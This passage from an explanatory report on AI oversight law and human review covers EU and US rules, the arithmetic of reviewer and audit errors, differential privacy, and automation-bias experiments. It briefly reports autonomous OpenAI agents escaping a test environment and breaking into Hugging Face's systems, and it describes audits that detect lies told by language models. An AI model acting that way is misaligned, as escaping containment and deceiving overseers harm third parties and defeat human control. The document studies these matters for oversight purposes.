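Article 6(3) of the AI Act contains a similar exemption. A system used in a sensitive area can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may over-rely on a system that only supports their decisions, and that providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, with no authority checking beforehand. A provider that wrongly claims the exemption also escapes Article 14, which deals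 with over-reliance. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, which probably rules it out for the cleaner's agency.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but it covers only those that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, so tools with less influence on hiring decisions are exempt.

Under these laws, human involvement can exempt an organization from giving notices, conducting audits or meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. None of the laws lets an organization drop human oversight because it has passed an audit or published a description of its system. Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human involvement makes other protections less necessary, even though human reviewers and auditors catch different errors.

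Lawmakers have also relaxed privacy rules where they decided that strict ones would prevent people from discovering discrimination. Checking whether the benefits system wrongly refuses more claimants from one ethnic group requires data on claimants' ethnicity, which the GDPR normally protects with special restrictions. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The AI Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

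### Measures that recur for frontier developers

For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, lawmakers rely mainly on disclosure. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, compared nine sets of measures up to June 2026. They were six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta identify four measures that appear throughout:

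- a safety framework, which describes how the developer will handle severe risks;
- publication of that framework, often with parts removed;
- an assessment of each model's dangerous capabilities;
- steps to reduce the risks.

Most of the nine also call for protecting the model from theft, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. Several state bills normally allow 15 days for a report, but 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The recurring measures do not include human review of individual outputs or protection of personal data.

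Lawmakers disagree most about independent audits. New York's legislators included mandatory outside evaluation in an early version of their bill but removed it after fierce opposition. California's added it to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the audit requirement in a bill it recently approved. The EU's Code of Practice also requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it can't find qualified evaluators. Companies said this requirement went beyond the AI Act, and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped lead work on the Code, replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

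Caroli and Mehta find that modest bills resembling what companies already do have become law, while the most demanding ones have failed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills includes this requirement. New York dropped a ban on deploying models that pose too great a risk. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily decided not to release its Mythos model to the public, and Caroli and Mehta note that no authority could have compelled it to withhold the model.

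The frameworks also differ in which models and harms they cover. California and New York cover developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The EU applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth as many, and its AI Office can extend them to smaller models. Current US bills define catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights. The US definition would probably not cover a model wrongly denying thousands of people a benefit.

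The EU has more power to enforce its rules. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, a company that breaches the duties for general-purpose models risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says enforcement has begun in areas including general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint independent auditors, inspect premises and demand access to the systems it supervises directly.

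### The proposals of 2026

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Caroli and Mehta report that it adopts the same core measures as the states and adds independent verification organizations, which Virginia and Connecticut had recently written into law. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Developers would have one set of rules, but a state such as Illinois might lose its audit requirement during that time.

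Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They objected that evaluators would not need a license and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under such a law, a developer could release a model even if an audit found a serious danger, provided the danger was not yet imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

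Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could also block risky training. This would fill the gap that most audit proposals leave, because the government could act on a bad result before the model existed. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

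Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, wants an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham's concern is that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so a government could sign the compact and still let software refuse housing benefits without a caseworker.

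Rules like these may favor large companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios (2026) reports in *AI leaders beg*. The term means regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. A company with billions in revenue can afford to host evaluators and write long risk assessments, while a start-up might spend much of its budget on them. Caroli and Mehta's account partly supports this suspicion. Mostly the same few companies commented on all the frameworks, and the provisions that survived resemble those companies' existing practices.

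Size thresholds address part of this objection, because a start-up with little revenue has no duties under the California and New York laws. The EU also caps fines at a lower level for smaller companies. But exempting small developers creates a different problem because, as Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047, smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones. A threshold based on what a model can do would address both concerns better than one based on revenue, but regulators would then have to test models from small companies too.

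The main duties already in law are as follows:

| Who | What they must do | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Design them so that people can oversee them effectively | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Deployers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority | Same dates | Same |
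| Organizations under the GDPR | Avoid solely automated significant decisions unless an exception applies | Since May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Organizations in the UK | Tell people about automated significant decisions and offer human intervention | Since February 2026 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Businesses in California that automate significant decisions | Give notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or human appeal | From 1 January 2027 | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional |
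| Developers of the most capable models in the EU | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models and report incidents | Enforcement since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Large frontier developers under California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million per violation |

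## What each safeguard can catch in principle

Most of these duties specify what an organization must do without specifying how many wrong decisions it must prevent. The arithmetic below shows what would have to be true for each safeguard to prevent any wrong decisions. Every number for the housing benefits agency is invented, so the totals matter less than how they change when one of the inputs changes.

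### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a year and the AI system gets 5% of them wrong, which makes 500 wrong decisions and 9,500 correct ones. A caseworker reviews every claim. She catches 40% of the errors and so corrects 200 decisions, but she also overturns 2% of the correct decisions, which creates 190 new errors. The agency ends up with 490 wrong decisions instead of 500. The improvement is this small because the system makes 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so overturning even 2% of the correct ones nearly cancels out her corrections.

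The same calculation works for any agency. Let e be the AI system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f, because she misses some errors and introduces others. Review helps only if the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

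e·d > (1 − e)·f

In the example, the caseworker is right to override the system on a 0.020 share of claims (the left side) and wrong to on a 0.019 share (the right side), so review reduces errors only slightly. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. An agency can check this by having somebody re-examine a random sample of overrides, without knowing the system's error rate.

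If the system improves while the caseworker's rates stay the same, she soon does more harm than good:

| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

Review breaks even when the system's error rate is f/(d + f), which is about 4.8% for this reviewer. At a 1% error rate, she more than doubles the number of errors, and she would have to overturn fewer than about one in 250 correct decisions to reduce it. This calculation gives a numerical basis for the Spanish data portal's paradox that oversight improves a system and so weakens the case for oversight.

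In practice, d and f would probably change too. A caseworker who sees only one error a week may stop looking for errors, and those left after several rounds of improvement may be the hardest to spot. She may also override less often, which lowers f. If she approves everything, both rates are zero and review only adds cost. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

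That difficulty is smaller when the reviewer can see something the system missed. A caseworker who has the cleaner's payslips does not need better judgment than the software. It also helps to review the cases the system gets wrong most often. Suppose 1,000 of the claims come from people with several employers, and the system gets a quarter of these wrong. A caseworker who reviews only those claims, and again corrects 40% of the wrong decisions and overturns 2% of the right ones, removes 100 errors and adds 15. This leaves 85 fewer errors, compared with ten fewer from reviewing every claim, and takes a tenth of the work.

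A simple count also treats all errors as equally bad. The cleaner could lose her home if she is refused, while paying someone who earns slightly too much costs the agency some money. Suppose all 10,000 decisions were refusals and 1% of them were wrong. The caseworker would restore the benefit to 40 people who qualify and grant it to 198 who don't. If one wrongful refusal is as bad as five wrongful payments, her review does slightly more good than harm, by 200 to 198, but choosing that weight is a political decision.

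### One fault behind many errors

Suppose that 200 of the original 500 errors come from the double counting of wages. An auditor has a 70% chance of detecting the fault and, if she reports it, there is an 80% chance that the software company repairs it. The chance of both is 56%, so the audit prevents an average of 112 errors a year. The actual number of errors left will be either 300, if the fault is repaired, or 500, if it isn't.

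On these inputs, the audit beats the caseworker easily, but a different assumption can reverse the order:

| What changes | Errors review prevents | Errors the audit prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 112 |
| The caseworker overturns 0.4% of correct decisions, not 2% | 162 | 112 |
| The chance of repair is 5%, not 80% | 10 | 7 |
| Every error has its own separate cause | 10 | 0 |
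| The AI's error rate is 1%, and the fault causes 40 of the 100 errors | −158 | 22 |

Every row assumes an equally skilled auditor. Her findings are nearly useless when nobody has to act on them, as is the case for most auditors who can only report and recommend. They are also useless when the errors share no pattern, such as typing mistakes scattered across the files.

The caseworker can correct a claim the same day, but the audit prevents no errors until the system is repaired. If the repair comes nine months into the year, the audit prevents 28 errors on average that year and 112 in each later year until somebody changes the system again.

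An agency that uses both safeguards can't simply add their effects. If the company repairs the fault, 300 errors remain. A caseworker who catches 40% of every kind of error then corrects 120 decisions and spoils 194, leaving 374 errors. Her review slightly reduced errors before the repair, but now it adds 74. If her screen never showed the payslips, however, all 200 of her original corrections were among the scattered errors. After the repair she still corrects those 200 and spoils 194, which leaves 294. Review and audit combine best when they catch different errors, and a caseworker who records the reason for each override can also give the auditor a first clue to a fault.

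### What an auditor needs

The 70% chance of detection depends on the evidence available to the auditor, including the number of cases. The hiring system described earlier selected four of ten men and three of ten women. Auditors divide a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group to get its impact ratio, which is 75% for women here. But in so small a sample, the difference could easily arise by chance.

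Auditors usually want a test that would raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if the rates were really equal (5% significance) and would detect a real difference of the given size 80% of the time (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 40% and 30%, n is about 356 people per group. Smaller differences need far larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the difference, so telling 40% from 35% takes about 1,470 per group. An employer that hires a few dozen people a year can't supply that many, and an auditor who wants to compare older women from one ethnic minority with everyone else may find too few people even at a large agency.

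The same formula shows how hard it is to tell whether review works. In the first example, the caseworker reduced the error rate from 5% to 4.9%. To detect that difference by comparing reviewed with unreviewed claims, the agency would need about 740,000 of each and the right answer to every one.

Besides sample size, auditors and companies argue over access to the inside of the model, which companies resist giving because of trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. They simulated three kinds of audit by training a small neural network to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and the size of its network, which was their measure of computing power.

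In one audit, researchers trained 1,650 small models and estimated the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. Data and computing power mattered most. For all but the smallest auditing networks, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error of the estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which already contain the necessary information.

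Another audit tested whether a developer was cheating by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better when it could see the model's raw scores, and better still when it could also see the values the model computes before its answer. A developer can easily fake a yes or no, but faking all of those values consistently is harder.

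The last audit looked for lies told by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each auditor by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers, the score averaged 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it was 0.92, and with both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.98. But on types of lies absent from the auditor's training, even the best-equipped versions averaged only 0.67, and extra data often lowered their scores.

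These results suggest that an outsider could check the housing agency for unequal refusal rates without seeing the software's code, if the agency supplied enough decisions. An auditor who suspects that the software company is showing her a cleaned-up version of the software needs to examine its internal workings. The first two simulations used tiny models and artificial data, so the size of the effects may not carry over to real audits, but the reasons for them probably do.

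Goyal and colleagues also describe how limited an outside investigation may be after a serious incident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. Any assurance level given to such an investigation would have to reflect those limits.

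### Who reads, who acts and who answers

Disclosure corrects an error only if the claimant notices it and appeals, and the agency then changes the decision. Suppose 400 of the agency's 500 errors are wrongful refusals, and every refusal letter gives the income figure that the system used. If 30% of the wrongly refused claimants spot the mistake, half of those appeal, and the agency corrects 80% of the appealed decisions, disclosure corrects 48 errors. It would correct few of the other 100 errors, which are wrongful payments, because hardly anyone appeals a decision to pay them.

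Because these shares multiply, a complete failure at any step prevents all corrections. Even a clear letter leads to none if the appeals office never replies. Doubling the number of people who understand the letter would double the number of corrections to 96, but only if the office could handle twice as many appeals. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be a random half. Green points out that many people harmed by a decision lack the means or knowledge to ask for human review, and that a remedy can be slow to arrive.

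When someone appeals, a person usually examines the case and replies, so for an individual, disclosure depends on human review rather than replacing it. Disclosure to the public can lead to a repair without a reviewer, but it takes just as many steps.

Claimants who go to court need far more than a clear letter. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) follows an American job applicant through a discrimination case. She must first show that the employer's tool disadvantages a protected group. The employer may reply that the tool serves a legitimate business need. To win, she must then prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that works about as well. With a modern AI system, this seems to require training a rival model, which few applicants can afford. If she asks for the employer's model or training data, the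 judge may accept that they are trade secrets.

Cen and colleagues propose a cheaper way to prove that a fairer tool exists. An expert trains as few as seven small models on a sample of the data and plots the best accuracy available at each level of disparity between the groups. A formula then extends the curve to models as large as the employer's. If the employer's tool falls well short of the curve, a fairer tool of similar quality should exist, even if nobody has built it. The employer would have to disclose only a small sample of the training data, the approximate size of the model and the amount of data used to train it. The researchers have tested the method on artificial data with one measure of fairness, so a court might reasonably want more evidence. But the method shows that a short disclosure designed to answer a particular legal question can be more useful than a long, general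 one.

### A limit on what data reveal

Privacy protection prevents a different kind of harm, the exposure of personal information. Organizations used to rely on removing names, which often fails. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released state employees' medical records without names or addresses but with each person's sex, birth date and zip code. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes how the graduate student Latanya Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and used it to look for the governor, William Weld, in the records. Six people in the city shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his zip code, so she could identify his record.

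Private facts can still leak when the data is blurred so that each person looks the same as several others. If an attacker can narrow the cleaner's record down to four, and all four people have debts, the attacker knows that she has debts. Totals can also reveal private facts. If the agency reports how many claimants it refused, and then how many it refused apart from the cleaner, subtracting one number from the other shows whether she was refused.

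Differential privacy sets a limit on what such releases can reveal. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise that allowing an organization to use your data in an analysis will make almost no difference to you. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record, and a procedure M that adds some randomness to its results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

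Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In words, adding or removing a person's record can make any result at most exp(ε) times as likely. When ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times, so an observer learns very little about whether the person was in the data. When ε is 5, it is about 148 times, which is a very weak limit. A looser version adds a small number, δ, to the right side of the inequality to allow for rare failures.

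To publish a count with this guarantee, the agency can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, the published number of refusals would typically be off by about ten. That hardly matters for a city with 3,000 refusals, but it would make the figure for a village with four refusals useless. The noise therefore distorts results most for small groups, for which auditors already have too few cases. Each further release about the same people also weakens the protection, and Dwork and Roth warn that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy under any method.

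The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Software vendors also offer it, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that these vendors may promise that nobody could ever identify a person in the data. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organizations judge such promises, which depend heavily on the value of the privacy parameter ε.

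Differential privacy does not check whether a decision is right. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study has affected him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so it has not violated his differential privacy. Similarly, the software company could train the benefits system with a very strict ε, and the system could still count the cleaner's wages twice. The guarantee covers the people in the training data and can't sensibly extend to the decision on her claim, because the system would then have to be almost as likely to reach the same result if her payslips were swapped for a stranger's.

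Differential privacy can even increase the number of wrong decisions. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) reports that it can lower a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more if ε is small enough to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. If the benefits system's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the agency would make 1,500 errors instead of 500. The caseworker with the original rates would then correct 600 errors and add 170, leaving 1,070. Her review would be much more useful than it was before the privacy protection because the system would make more errors for her to correct.

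Domingo-Ferrer doubts that models trained on personal data always need such strong protection. An attacker trying to learn whether a neighbor's record was in the training data must rule out that the record belonged to someone similar, which is rarely possible unless the data cover the whole population. But Domingo-Ferrer also quotes researchers who found that only differentially private training completely stopped language models from memorizing parts of their data. An agency therefore has to weigh the risk of a leak, which may never happen, against the errors that the protection will certainly cause.

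### What a count of errors leaves out

Many people would reject the assumption, used so far, that a safeguard is worth only as much as the errors it prevents. Two agencies might each get 5% of claims wrong, but one lets claimants explain their circumstances to an official who must respond, while the other just sends a final letter. A claimant whom both would rightly refuse still has reason to prefer the first, even though neither would pay her. The first agency respects her right to be heard, which an audit or a published error rate cannot satisfy because she takes part in neither.

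A hearing can also change what counts as an error. Anyone with the right figures can apply an income limit. But if the law also allows payments in cases of "exceptional hardship", officials have to decide what that means for a particular person, and there may be no correct answer to compare the system's output with. Green cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context. The legal scholar Danielle Citron has warned that automation threatens due process because people often get no notice and no real chance to challenge a decision.

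It doesn't follow that people should have a right to a human decision in every case. Green also cites another legal scholar, Aziz Huq, who argues that such a general right may be inadvisable. Human discretion can be unfair too. In several American studies that Green reviews, judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A right to be heard on appeal by someone who can change the result would address much of the concern about dignity without requiring a person to decide every claim.

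Responsibility is another reason to involve a person, since a claimant can't hold software to account. But the person nearest the machine may get the blame for things she couldn't control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

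Elish's main examples are accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off emergency pumps and made a partial meltdown worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated flight. All 228 people on board died. Under certification rules, the autopilot had worked correctly because it gave the pilots time to take over, so only the pilots were considered to have failed.

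After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was switched off.

A caseworker who has two minutes for each claim and sees only the claimant's total income is in a similar position. If a newspaper reports the cleaner's case, the agency can blame the caseworker because she signed the refusal. She did make a mistake, but the people who designed her screen and set her workload made it likely.

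Elish does not think that automation always produces scapegoats or makes the world more dangerous; flying has become much safer with it. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer, partly because investigators had traced the fault before the accidents became widely known and the technicians had no way of seeing it. Her cases are few, and she chose them to explain an idea rather than to measure how often scapegoating happens. They also don't show that removing the operator would direct the blame to the right people. If no caseworker signs the refusals, the agency may blame the software company and the company may blame the payroll data, leaving nobody to answer for the decision.

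### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green concludes that governments rely too heavily on individual reviewers. He examined 41 documents on government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and the rules for two controversial risk-scoring tools. The documents restrict decisions made solely by machines, preserve officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm, or demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and usually override it in the wrong cases. In the earlier formula's terms, he thinks e·d is usually smaller than (1 − e)·f.

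Green also objects that requiring a reviewer makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it changes no sentences, and that if it does change them, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough.

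A human reviewer also lets officials and vendors "have it both ways", as Green puts it: they can praise the algorithm when it works and blame the staff when it doesn't. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed bad detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would instead make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is acceptable. It has to rule out uses that violate basic rights, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone.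 In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if it can show that this improves their decisions. Any plan for human review also needs evidence, first from experiments with ordinary people and then from tests with the staff who would do the reviewing.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the proposal. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. Under his scheme, the housing agency might automate the income calculation after testing it thoroughly but leave decisions about exceptional hardship to people.

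One objection to Green is that he judges reviewers by how they perform under bad conditions. He accepts that it is unclear how much they could improve. In some experiments, results were better when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice, and staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green answers that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system that violates people's rights.

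Green's default in favor of human decisions can also lead to more errors. If an agency handles 10,000 claims a year, and caseworkers working alone get 8% wrong while the system gets 5% wrong, each year the agency spends on reports and hearings before it adopts the system means 300 extra errors. Green's tests would show this difference, but only after someone has run them.

The evidence for institutional oversight also falls short of what Green demands for human review. A council can approve a report that few of its members understand, much as a caseworker can approve a claim that she hasn't read. Green himself calls meaningful public participation an open challenge. A council that approves the benefits system also can't notice that the system has counted the cleaner's wages twice. Human reviewers might notice, and Green would let the agency rely on them once it has proved that they can do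 the job.

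## Human review in experiments and at work

Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments to test whether reviewers can do the job. They have also studied judges, admissions officers and software developers at work, though less often. Review improved decisions in some of these settings and made them worse in others. The reviewers' working conditions seem to explain much of the difference.

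Reviewers can fail by accepting bad automated advice (automation bias) or by rejecting good advice. Psychologists call a general distrust of automated advice "algorithm aversion." *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it makes fewer mistakes than people do. A fair experiment has to count both kinds of failure, because if it counted only missed errors, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

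### What experiments had shown by 2024

Green, who doubts that reviewers help, ran some of the early experiments. In 2019, he and Chen had participants predict whether defendants would reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. For high-risk defendants, the effect of the advice also differed by race.

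Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in 2024 when they combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better than people, but the combination beat both when people were better. Working together tended to hurt performance when the task was making decisions and improve it when the task was creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear difference in either direction.

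Beating the better of the two is a demanding test, and a team can fail it while still doing better than people alone. But it is the right test for a safeguard, because an agency that already has a system wants to know whether adding a caseworker will reduce errors. AI systems have improved greatly since those experiments. As they improve, more tasks fall into the group where adding a person usually made results worse, unless the person can contribute something the system lacks.

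### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

Several later experiments gave reviewers advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. In the largest one with professionals, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece checked a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the student's work showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, worth 8 points, so the mark was three points too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, worth 2 points, so it was three points too lenient. The researchers told about half of each group that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI system had.

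Teachers who believed a colleague had given the harsh mark ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for those who believed it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. (The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%.) When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

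The 22% is not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI. The larger failure is that even when teachers thought they were correcting a colleague, they left an average gap nearly half the size of the original error, although the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Much of the problem therefore comes from reviewing somebody else's decision at all, and the AI label makes it worse. The direction of the error is the worrying part for the housing agency, because a wrongful refusal is closer to a harsh mark than to a lenient one.

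Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after they had chosen a mark, and on average they rated AI graders as less able than human ones, even when the grading was harsh. The effect was largest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were too uncertain to say who makes the best reviewer.

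Beck and colleagues studied the effort a correction takes. They showed 2,784 people in the United States tables from company reports and asked whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the "AI" answers themselves to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark an answer as wrong, while others also had to type in the right figure.

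People who had to type corrections made fewer of them. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. That advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. Neither score is impressive. Four of the seven answers that counted were wrong, so someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%.

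The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they couldn't recognize without understanding the reporting rules. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People who distrusted AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But they also rejected more correct answers, so their advantage probably depends on the high error rate. If only one answer in a hundred had been wrong, the same suspicion might well have lowered their accuracy.

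In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that reviewers intervened least on the worst recommendations. Their 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national math test. They saw nine facts about each high school student, such as favorite subject and family background, and a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged. The other group could adjust it and did so 63% of the time, but its predictions were slightly worse, missing the true rank by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 for the first group.

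Participants adjusted 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and when they adjusted the least accurate ones, they changed them by less. The difference is small, and participants probably let bad recommendations through because they couldn't tell which ones were bad. For example, a reviewer and a model working from the same profile would both underestimate a student who does much better than her background suggests. Participants who could make adjustments still felt more confident in their predictions, so review increased trust even though it made the predictions slightly less trustworthy.

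Researchers have also tried to make reviewers more alert, for example by having them judge a case before they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied this order in two experiments in which participants judged defendants, and found that wrong advice affected their judgments. Asking for the reviewer's view first is a simple precaution that, as Green noted, has improved results in some experiments, but it loses much of the time the system was supposed to save.

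Warning people that an AI can make mistakes is even cheaper. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings in medical tasks. In one, 93% of the people who were warned later reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and noticing that a system makes mistakes is easier than finding the mistake in a particular case.

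Letting reviewers do their own research may not help either. Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers in Britain answers that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had written to hard questions about law, surgery and an invented language. After checking the answers online, the freelancers were more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Half also received the model's suggestions on what to look up, which brought no overall benefit.

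Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either did alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This can raise a team's score, but it provides less and less oversight as models improve, because people can't judge the model's answers to questions they don't know.

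### When people and AI do better together

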